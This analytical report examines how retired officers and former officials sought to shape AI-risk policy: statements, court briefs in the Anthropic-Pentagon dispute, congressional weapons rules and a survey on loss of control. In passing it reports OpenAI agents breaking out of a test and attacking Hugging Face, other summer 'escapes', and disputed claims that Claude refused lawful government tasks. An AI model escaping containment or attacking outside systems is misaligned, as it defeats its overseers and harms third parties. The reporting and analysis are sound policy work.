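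In *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, Glenn Beck interviewed Tegmark a few hours after the release. Beck read out some of the names, including Bannon, Rice and Prince Harry, and asked what they had in common. He did not mention Mullen, who came directly after Rice on the list as Zvi recorded it later that month. Beck said he disagreed with many of the signers on almost everything, and he attributed the breadth of the list to the scale of the danger. Rice was useful to him because she is a Democrat, and her national security experience did not come up.

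Blaze Media (2025), Beck's company, relayed his appeal to sign the statement without naming either former official. Turning Point USA listed both, with their former posts, alongside Bannon and Beck, but didn't comment on them. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opened its criticism of the statement by naming Steve Wozniak, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the excerpt in Ground News' *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025). Nobody in this small sample of conservative opinion treated Mullen's rank as a reason to believe the warning or as something a critic had to answer.

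The administration was unreceptive. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, noted that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. David Sacks had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" the week before.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence, which is stricter than the statement because it sets no conditions for lifting the ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Republicans who first hear of the idea from Sanders, a socialist, may well reject it for that reason. Mullen's name would then be more useful to campaigners than it was in 2025, unless Republicans already see him as an opponent.

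### Praise for a book that predicts extinction

In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their institute, MIRI, had assumed that few people would publicly back such a blunt title, but admitted in *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that it might have been too pessimistic. The book's website carries praise from five people under the heading "National Security". Four of them held government or military posts: Wolfsthal, Suzanne Spaulding, R.P. Eddy and retired Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan.

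Shanahan has more experience with AI than almost any other retired general. In a 36-year career he set up Project Maven, one of the armed forces' first large AI programmes, and then became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where Beall also worked. He is now an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, according to its *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026). He also wrote the foreword to a 2026 survey of national-security professionals.

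Shanahan does not accept the book's central prediction. "I'm skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction," he wrote, though he added that this might reflect "a failure of imagination on my part". He praised the book for reminding readers that every transformative technology has brought both promise and peril. He thought the time was right for "prudent steps to guard against worst-case outcomes", and that the proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

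Retired officers reasoned the same way about climate change, but the argument supports modest precautions better than drastic ones. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand might gladly support better testing but refuse to halt development worldwide, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Shanahan did not say how likely he thought extinction was, or which of their proposals he would adopt.

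Wolfsthal found the case that AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity "compelling" and expected companies to keep developing it unless governments acted together. Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, called the issue "incredibly serious" but told readers that they did not have to agree with the book's prediction or its prescriptions.

The website also carries a shorter selection of praise, in which Yudkowsky and Soares keep Shanahan's doubt about extinction but cut the remark in which Spaulding left room for disagreement. Shanahan, the one who doubts the prediction in the title, is probably the most likely of the three to persuade Republican readers, because he was a career officer, while Wolfsthal and Spaulding both served under Obama.

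### Des Browne and the British campaign

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also signed the statement. He explained why in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. He claims no technical knowledge, but argues that political leaders have a duty to listen when the scientists who build a technology warn that it could end humanity.

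Browne compares the situation with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists involved had worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. He says that leading AI scientists cannot offer the same reassurance about superintelligence, because they see no technical means of controlling it.

Browne then draws on his own work on nuclear weapons, which cannot improve themselves, copy themselves or resist being shut down. People firmly controlled these weapons, yet avoiding disaster still took statecraft, luck and some very narrow escapes. He does not want to rely on the same luck with systems that nobody controls. He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states to ban it globally. He expects governments to agree because none gains from a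 technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty.

That expectation is the weakest part of his case. It holds only if governments believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Those that think they could control it have a strong reason to want to get it first. Browne cannot give them an independent reason to change their minds, because he takes the claim that it would be uncontrollable from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies.

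Browne also supports ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which British parliamentarians endorse, is milder than his own commentary. It warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but asks the government only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* named Browne and Zac Goldsmith, a former environment minister, among the campaign's leaders. By July 2026, more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign, according to Fortune (2026).

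Several of those supporters are Conservatives, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. This is broader support from the right than American campaigners for a ban have won among sitting legislators, but it is hard to attribute to Browne. ControlAI has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in Britain and three other countries, and says thousands of messages from the public helped persuade British lawmakers. A Conservative MP can also endorse binding regulation without supporting a ban.

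### Signatures, reservations and arguments

| Former official | What he or she supported | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Statement | None found |
| Rice, national security adviser | Statement | None found |
| Beall, Pentagon AI centre | Statement | Researchers warn of extinction |
| Wolfsthal, National Security Council | Statement and book | AI could escape control; companies will not stop by themselves |
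| Eddy, National Security Council | Book | A warning that calls for guardrails |
| Spaulding, Department of Homeland Security | Book | A serious issue, whether or not the prediction is right |
| Shanahan, Air Force lieutenant general | Book | Prudence, despite doubts about extinction |
| Browne, British defence secretary | Statement and ControlAI's campaign | A full argument based on nuclear weapons |

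Mullen's signature shows that someone with a reputation to lose considers the demand respectable. Tegmark told Beck that this was the point of the statement. He said many people who worried about superintelligence had kept quiet for fear of sounding like Luddites, and he wanted them to know that they weren't crazy or alone. A signature can reassure these people, but it doesn't give doubters any argument or evidence to evaluate.

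An endorsement like Shanahan's shows how far the speaker agrees. His doubt also makes the rest of the endorsement more believable, because a general who was only doing the publisher a favour would have had little reason to mention it. A conservative who finds talk of extinction far-fetched can accept Shanahan's advice without changing that view. But opponents can quote him as a military AI expert who praised the book without believing it.

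Browne's readers can test each step of his argument for themselves, so they need to trust him only where he relies on what he saw in office. His career matters most in getting them to start reading.

It is unclear which of these would persuade Republican voters most. Participants in the climate experiments read a whole article or appeal from a military messenger, but people who hear about the statement usually see a general's or admiral's name in a list with actors and royalty.

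### Does a career in command count as expertise?

According to Zvi, Ball said that he and Tegmark disagreed in an important way about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. Mullen's career gives him no way to decide which of them is right, because commanding a fleet does not teach anyone how a neural network comes to pursue a goal. If he believes that superintelligence would escape control, he probably got that belief from scientists like those who signed with him, so his signature adds little evidence to theirs.

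Defenders of such advocacy can reply that governments have to act while scientists still disagree, and that officers have spent their careers making such decisions. Officers also know how complex systems fail, because they have seen equipment pass its tests and then break down in the field, and have seen crews trust a machine because it worked yesterday.

Shanahan is the best example for this reply. He told senators in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023) that he was the only senior officer to have set up and led two Pentagon organisations for putting AI into use. He has written about the risks of AI in nuclear command in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He has also said that no language model in its current form belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, a remark Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force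 General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. His experience bears directly on these judgements about whether a system is reliable enough for a particular military job. Whether a future system would resist its developers is a different question. His years of working with AI left him doubtful about extinction, so campaigners cannot cite them as support for the book's main claim.

Officers can also claim to understand arms races. On Beck's programme, however, Tegmark, a physicist, made the argument about arms races. Like Beall, he distinguished a race for dominance from a "suicide race" to superintelligence. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union competed fiercely but never fought a nuclear war because each knew it would be suicide and knew that the other side knew. Tegmark thought China's leaders, who prize control, would avoid superintelligence for the same reason.

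Someone with Mullen's background could explain the limits of this comparison. Mutual fear kept the two countries from using their nuclear weapons, but they still built tens of thousands of them. The signers consider building superintelligence dangerous in itself, so fear would have to prevent construction as well. Both governments had also seen what a nuclear bomb does, while nobody has seen a superintelligence escape. A ban would therefore depend more on inspections than on deterrence, as arms-control treaties do. Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs when the United States and Russia signed one such treaty, New START, in 2010, and he could explain to conservatives what inspectors can and cannot verify.

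## Letters in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In spring 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the maker of Claude, former officials wrote to Congress and filed briefs in two courts. They addressed who decides when a weapon kills, a subject much closer to their careers than superintelligence.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".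 In early March the Pentagon formally listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. This label keeps a supplier's products out of defence work, and the Pentagon had never publicly used it against an American company.

### Two opposite worries about Claude

On 9 January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order appeared in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Common Cause (2026), a government-accountability group, quotes his aim of using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The strategy also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

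For many military tasks, it is reasonable to use an imperfect model now instead of waiting for a better one. If a model that sorts maintenance records occasionally makes an odd mistake, a mechanic can correct it, and waiting a year might do more harm. The risk is much harder to justify for a weapon that picks its own targets, because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made roughly this argument in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with him. Amodei wrote that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and the company feared that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

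The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task when a commander needed it. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Representative McGuire raised the same fear at the House roundtable in April.

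The California court found less to support this fear. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them. The government's lawyers also cited refusals by Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the commercial version, not the one for national-security users.

OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out the same two uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon has accepted such limits from at least one supplier, though the exact wording may restrict it less than Anthropic's did. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national-security strategy, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence.

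### The letter to Congress

On 5 March, 35 people wrote to the Republican chairmen and the senior Democrats of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the letter in full. Sixteen of the signers listed a military rank or a former national-security post. They did not state their party affiliations, but several have careers that make their affiliation clear.

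| Group | Signers | Known political ties |
|---|---|---|
| Former service secretaries | Richard Danzig and Carlos Del Toro (Navy); F. Whitten Peters (Air Force) | Danzig and Peters served under Clinton, Del Toro under Biden |
| Retired generals and admirals | Donald Arthur, Robert Felderman, Donald Guter, Charles Harr, Michael Hayden, Randy Manner, Mark Montgomery, William Owens | Hayden ran the CIA under George W. Bush but backed Biden in 2020; Montgomery worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee under John McCain, a Republican |
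| Other former officials | Brad Carson (Army), Diana Banks Thompson and Morgan Plummer (Defense Department), Philip Reiner (National Security Council), Paul Rosenzweig (Homeland Security) | Carson was a Democratic congressman; Reiner served under Obama, Rosenzweig under George W. Bush |
| Some of the other signers | Chris Stewart; staff of the R Street Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation; Randi Weingarten; the heads of Public Citizen and Demand Progress | Stewart was a Republican congressman; the two institutes lean right; Weingarten leads a teachers' union allied with Democrats, and the last two groups are progressive |

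The signers' main argument was legal. Congress gave the Pentagon power over supply-chain risks to keep out companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow. The signers called it a "category error" to use that power against an American company that had openly refused a customer's terms. They argued that other companies would learn they could face ruin for disagreeing with the government about the safety of their own products, and that such coercion raised serious First Amendment concerns.

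The signers defended Anthropic's two limits as mainstream positions. They wrote that a ban on fully autonomous weapons is "consistent with" the laws of armed conflict. They did not say the laws require one, and Pentagon policy does not require one either. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this standard has lacked a clear definition. A week before the signers wrote, Common Cause, the Alliance for Secure AI and the libertarian group Young Americans for Liberty had told Congress that the directive demands "meaningful human control", which would be a stricter rule than the Pentagon's.

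The signers asked Congress to limit by law the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, investigate the treatment of Anthropic, and reserve supply-chain designations for foreign threats. They said Congress should define the red lines rather than leave them to contract negotiations between a military department and a company, a position that a legislator who disliked Anthropic could support.

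The signers used China only as a supporting argument. They wrote that the United States is in "an AI race it cannot afford to lose" and that blacklisting a leading American company would weaken the country. Carson and Montgomery had both signed the letter against H20 chip sales to China the year before, and evidently saw no conflict between that position and keeping a human in charge of American weapons.

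The former officials attracted more attention in this dispute than Admiral Mullen had when he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Washington Technology's *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute* (2026) and Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics* mentioned them in the headline, although they were fewer than half of the signers. Journalists have an obvious reason to ask retired officers about a dispute involving the Pentagon.

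### What the retired officers told the courts

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March, and 22 former military leaders filed a brief supporting it. They included Hayden, former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and Thad Allen, the retired Coast Guard admiral who led the government's response to Hurricane Katrina. They accused Hegseth of "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

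The officers argued that a military grounded in law grows weaker when its civilian leaders act without a legal basis. They also warned that companies might stop working with the Pentagon, which would leave soldiers with worse equipment (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*). Their most practical point was that many military systems contained Claude, and that sudden uncertainty about it could disrupt planning and put troops at risk during operations already under way. They could speak from experience here, because retired commanders know what happens when a unit loses a tool in the middle of an operation. The officers did not mention the war with Iran, which had started shortly after Trump's announcement.

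The former officers told the court about law and readiness and left the technical case to engineers. Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI said in a brief that the best current systems cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous targeting. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) states that the group filed this brief for the engineers, and the group's director had also signed the letter to Congress. Dividing the work between officers and engineers was sensible, and it avoided the gap in technical knowledge that weakens a general's warning about superintelligence.

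Law360 lists a separate California brief by other former senior national-security officials. According to MLex's *Former national security officials say Anthropic risk designation 'pretextual'* (2026), a group of former officials, diplomats and intelligence professionals told the appeals court in Washington in April that the designation was "pretextual", meaning that the stated security reason hid the real one.

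The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while both limits were in force, and that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

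The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation in April, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The law before this court does not require a hostile motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the case depended on Anthropic's actions rather than its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

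Lin found retaliation, as the 22 officers had argued. But Anthropic had argued it too, and the evidence came largely from the government's own emails and public statements, so the officers may have made no difference. In Washington, a brief from former officials did not persuade the majority, two judges nominated by Trump. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, thought her colleagues had stretched the wording of the law.

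### Silence from the administration

The Pentagon declined to comment on the officers' brief because the case was before a court. Neither Trump nor Hegseth seems to have publicly answered the former officials or dismissed them as partisan. They directed their attacks at Anthropic. The Pentagon's spokesman wrote that the September ruling "completely validates" the department's position.

The administration could easily have called the signatories partisan, since all three former service secretaries on the letter had worked for Democratic presidents and Hayden had opposed Trump's re-election in 2020. It may have thought that attacking retired admirals would draw more attention to their argument, or it may not have considered them worth a reply.

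The two Republican chairmen who received the letter, Senator Roger Wicker and Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama, do not seem to have replied publicly either. Two House members who did challenge Hegseth over the designation, George Whitesides and Chrissy Houlahan, are Democrats. They complained in their letter that the designation kept the armed forces from using advanced AI tools for cyber defence, according to the summary from Whitesides' office, *Reps. Whitesides, Houlahan Demand Pentagon Explain Cybersecurity Capability Gap*.

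Timing probably helps explain this cool reception. Trump had denounced Anthropic six days before the signers wrote to Congress, so any Republican who sided with them would have contradicted the president. Guisinger and Saunders' experiments suggest that people rely on their own party once an issue divides the parties, and Trump had already made this one partisan. Lack of expertise can't explain the reception, because weapons and military law are what these officials know best.

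### Why the June letter began with Vance

In June Brad Carson, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, and Mark Beall asked Congress to put rules on autonomous weapons into the annual defence authorisation bill, which the House Armed Services Committee was about to amend. They wanted a human operator to approve every target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", and said nobody should have to rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations.

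Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight* presented the letter as an echo of Vice President JD Vance, who had said a week earlier that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. The three did not explain this choice, but the advantage is plain. In June a Republican who wanted human control of weapons could quote the vice president, whereas in March he had to defend a company that Trump called a threat to national security. Carson, a Democrat who had publicly defended Anthropic, particularly needed such political cover.

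The climate experiment by Bolsen and colleagues offers some support for this tactic, because only Republican politicians, not military leaders, seemed to raise Republican support for new laws. If that pattern holds for AI, Vance's name at the top of the letter would have done more to persuade Republicans than the Pentagon posts listed in it.

The tactic also has a drawback, because almost everyone can agree with Vance's principle. In March the American commander in the Middle East, Admiral Brad Cooper, had already promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In a poll by Carson's group, 75% of Americans said they wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. Once everybody accepts the principle, the remaining disagreement is over what counts as a human decision, and Vance's remark gives little guidance on that.

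Suppose 50 enemy drones approach a ship within one minute. An operator who had to approve each shot would have 1.2 seconds per drone, which is too little time to exercise judgment. Carson, Steinhauser and Beall would have to allow an exception for such defences or accept that some drones would get through. Military critics could fairly raise this problem. It doesn't arise in an attack planned over several hours, because the operator has time to look.

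### What human command would prevent

In these letters, the former officials wanted reliable weapons, lawful orders and a human who answers for the result. These aims differ from the competition agenda, although the March signers mentioned the race. Requiring a human to approve each target may slow American forces down, and advocates of faster military adoption could object to the rule for that reason.

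The letters' programme is not aimed at misalignment either. A drone that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher has made an error in carrying out the task its commander set, and a person who looks at the image in time can stop the strike. That check would not have helped when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test and attacked Hugging Face, because nobody was choosing targets. Limits on surveillance address misuse by restraining officials who might turn an obedient model on the public.

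The two subjects overlap. Judge Lin recorded as undisputed that language models can produce responses that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and that this risk grows when the models act with little supervision. The signers of the March letter could have made this point about autonomous weapons but did not, and their argument would apply equally to a weapon whose software had no goals.

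By the end of the year the White House was asking more of AI companies on alignment than Hegseth had in January. On 3 December it met the companies that had signed the September accord, including Anthropic. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that the companies agreed to announce controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The summer's escapes and attacks are a likelier cause of this change than anything retired officers had written about autonomous weapons.

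### What Congress did about weapons and nuclear launch

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defence bill on 10 June. The senators kept the Pentagon's phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specified what it would require. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. The weapon would have to fail safely and keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

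The Senate's standard falls short of what Carson, Steinhauser and Beall had requested. They wanted an operator to approve the target before an attack, but the Senate's standard would apparently let a weapon choose and attack a target itself while an operator watched with a means of stopping it. The senators also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems. They left checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

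The committee was stricter on nuclear weapons. Its text forbids the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", with no qualifier about appropriate levels. This would also protect against a misaligned system, because the ban applies whatever reason an AI might have for launching. But the senators did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, to forbid the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could still make the final decision from a target list that a machine had drawn up, perhaps with only minutes to question it.

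The provisions came mostly from a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted them, which is the best evidence that some Republicans were open to the substance of the former officials' requests, but does not show that the former officials persuaded them. Reed had received the March letter, but Vance had also endorsed human control by then, and members of both parties had sought the ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions since 2023.

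Carson's group complained in May that the House draft did not match the scale of the change in warfare. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate never debated its own bill because a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff of the two committees then negotiated a compromise, which Congress had not passed by early December. The rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch will become law only if the negotiators keep them and Congress acts before 3 January 2027. Otherwise the bill expires and Congress starts again on a new one under the Democrats, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee.

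## What 111 national-security professionals said in 2026

Former officials who sign letters and testify have chosen to speak, so their views may not be typical of people with similar careers. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked 111 national-security professionals more than 70 questions and kept their answers confidential. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the results in September in *AI and the Future of National Security*. Most respondents thought there was a real chance of losing control of AI, and many wanted more caution than the witnesses who testified about China had asked for.

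### Who answered

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced the project in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which released the Statement on Superintelligence eight days later. The funder wanted to educate policymakers about what human-level AI would mean for national security, according to *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025). A funder's cause may influence the choice of questions, though it doesn't make the answers false. Two of the four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also helped refine the questionnaire.

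IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in interviews and the rest online. IST offered each of them $150.

Of these 111 people, 87% were serving or had served in the U.S. government. The median respondent had ten years of government experience, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. More named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise (55%) than defence (35%) or intelligence (16%). Most (93%) had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they probably knew more about AI than most retired officers do, and may have worried about it more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative and may contain too many people who consider AI important.

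IST did not publish separate results for current and former officials, or for Republicans and Democrats. The published results therefore don't show whether retired officers are more worried than serving ones, or whether conservatives in the profession are less worried than their colleagues.

### Misuse comes first

IST asked respondents to rank the three greatest threats from AI to American national security.

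| Threat | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

National-security professionals ranked misuse and disinformation highest, which is unsurprising because both involve people using AI as a weapon. Ceding agency is closer to loss of control, but slower. Officials would hand decisions to AI one at a time until they no longer knew how to take them back. This could happen even if every system worked as its developers intended. One respondent worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about the human skills that would fade as a result.

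When IST asked about military uses of AI, respondents worried most that it would speed up operations beyond what commanders can control. They ranked weapons that kill without human authorisation second and an adversary's AI eroding American technological superiority third, though Pottinger and Feith had built their testimony around the American lead.

### Loss of control: a median, not a headcount

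IST also asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) got this result wrong in its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), where it wrote that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. It repeated the mistake on the web page for the report, *AI and the Future of National Security*.

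Suppose five people put the probability of losing control of AI at 5%, 15%, 33%, 80% and 90%. Their median is 33%, but two of the five, or 40%, think loss of control is more likely than not. IST has not published this share for its respondents, but it must be between about a quarter and a half, because about a quarter answered 75% or more and at most half answered above 33%.

Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, exaggerated the result in a different way at the launch event. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes her as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Someone very confident of that would have answered 90% or more, not 33%. DiMolfetta's headline, that dozens of officials saw at least a 10% chance, was closer to the data.

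Even that result depends on who chose to take part. If all 111 answered the question, about 97 of them said 10% or more. Those 97 would be 28% of everyone IST invited even if all 239 people who did not complete the survey would have given a lower figure. That assumption is extreme, and the true share is probably much higher, but it covers only the people IST knew or heard about, not the whole profession.

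Respondents were less worried about mass death. IST defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10 million deaths, and 26% of respondents put the chance of one before 2050 at 10% or more. A majority thought the chance of human extinction within 50 years was below 1%. Many respondents therefore thought AI could escape control without killing millions of people. They may have expected someone to regain control in time, or counted brief and limited escapes as loss of control. The press release describes a loss of control with "no way to regain it", but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not mention this condition when reporting the estimates.

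The ambiguity became important six days after the survey closed, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken out of a test. Anyone who counts the Hugging Face breach as AI operating outside human control would now have to answer 100%. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. They would probably have raised the estimates, but finding out by how much would require another survey.

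### How well can these people forecast?

The median respondent expected AI with human-level ability in every domain by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for AI that significantly surpasses humans in every domain was 2038, although 20 said this would never happen. While 39% were confident that there would be reliable warning signs before human-level AI, another 39% were sceptical.

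For these forecasts, IST asked each person for the years by which the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The years should run from earliest to latest, because the chance that an event has happened can't fall over time. Two people gave them in reverse, and another 17 gave them in some other impossible order. Some may have misread the question, but 19 is a lot of mistakes from a group of 111. This is a reason to treat the group's estimates of loss of control as a rough guide to how worried they are, not as a measurement of the danger.

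A few respondents rejected the idea of forecasting human-level AI. They argued that companies define it to suit themselves and attract investment, and that it is of little use to policymakers. Others wrote that the national-security community pays too little attention to misalignment and has no procedure for acting on a warning sign.

It is hard to say whether these professionals are more worried than AI experts. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes a survey of 272 AI experts, who judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These experts seem more pessimistic than IST's respondents, but the MIT researchers counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, and a single very bad cyberattack might cost that much.

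Of the roughly two dozen people who answered IST's questions on biological and chemical weapons, 33% thought AI already made biological weapons meaningfully easier to develop, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the launch audience that this was more agreement than she usually finds among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. If she is right, national-security professionals may be more alarmed than the people who know the techniques best, perhaps because they overestimate what AI can do in a laboratory or because they are more aware of who would want to misuse it.

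### How 61% can put the risk at or above their own limit

IST asked how much risk of a catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Among respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, while 12% set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. IST also asked respondents to estimate the risk, and reported that 61% of those who answered both questions put it at or above their own limit.

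Respondents gave ranges, not exact figures. Consider three imaginary respondents who all think the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%:

| Respondent | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% to under 5% | Below 1% | Above her limit |
| Ben | 1% to under 5% | 1% to under 5% | In the same range |
| Carla | 1% to under 5% | 20% or higher | Below her limit |

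Anna thinks a disaster is unlikely but finds even a small chance of 10 million deaths unacceptable. Ben's exact views are unclear. He might put the risk at 2% and accept up to 4%, but IST would still count him among those "at or above" their limit.

Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them (45%) were like Anna, nine (16%) were like Ben and 22 (39%) were like Carla. Anna's and Ben's groups together make up the 61%. That is 34 people, fewer than a third of the 111 respondents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their discussion that "most" experts believe the risk already exceeds their own threshold, but only 45% of the 56 clearly thought so.

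The question also covered every kind of catastrophe that AI might cause. A terrorist who used a chatbot to help make a virus would count, even if the chatbot did only what its developers intended. Since respondents ranked misuse as the greatest threat, many of them probably had it in mind. At the launch, however, Tkeshelashvili presented the result as a view about losing control of AI.

### Speed, China and arms control

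Among respondents, 32% leaned towards safer AI development, 29% leaned towards faster development, and 38% wanted a balance. If all 111 answered the question, only about three more people leaned towards safety than towards speed, so the survey is weak evidence that the profession prefers caution.

They were more cautious about which systems to build. Only 10% would prioritise AI that is both highly autonomous and able to do almost anything. Most of the rest preferred systems with little autonomy, a narrow purpose, or both. Frontier companies are trying to build autonomous, general AI agents, so a programme based on these preferences would be quite different from the industry's current work.

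Fifty-four percent of respondents thought AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely, and only 7% thought it would reduce the risk. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. When describing success, more respondents wrote about preventing a conflict than winning one, though a vocal minority insisted on American primacy.

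Despite support for agreements, respondents rated international coordination the least effective of six ways to reduce catastrophic risk. They rated testing of models highest, with 74% scoring it four or five out of five. Some supporters of arms control doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement, and others wanted governments to begin with non-binding norms.

When asked what AI offered humanity, more than half of the respondents mentioned health and medicine. About a third wrote about faster scientific discovery, more than a quarter about material abundance or less work, and a smaller group about education. People who believe AI will cure diseases have a reason to want it soon, which may help explain why so few respondents strongly preferred safety to speed.

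### Red lines

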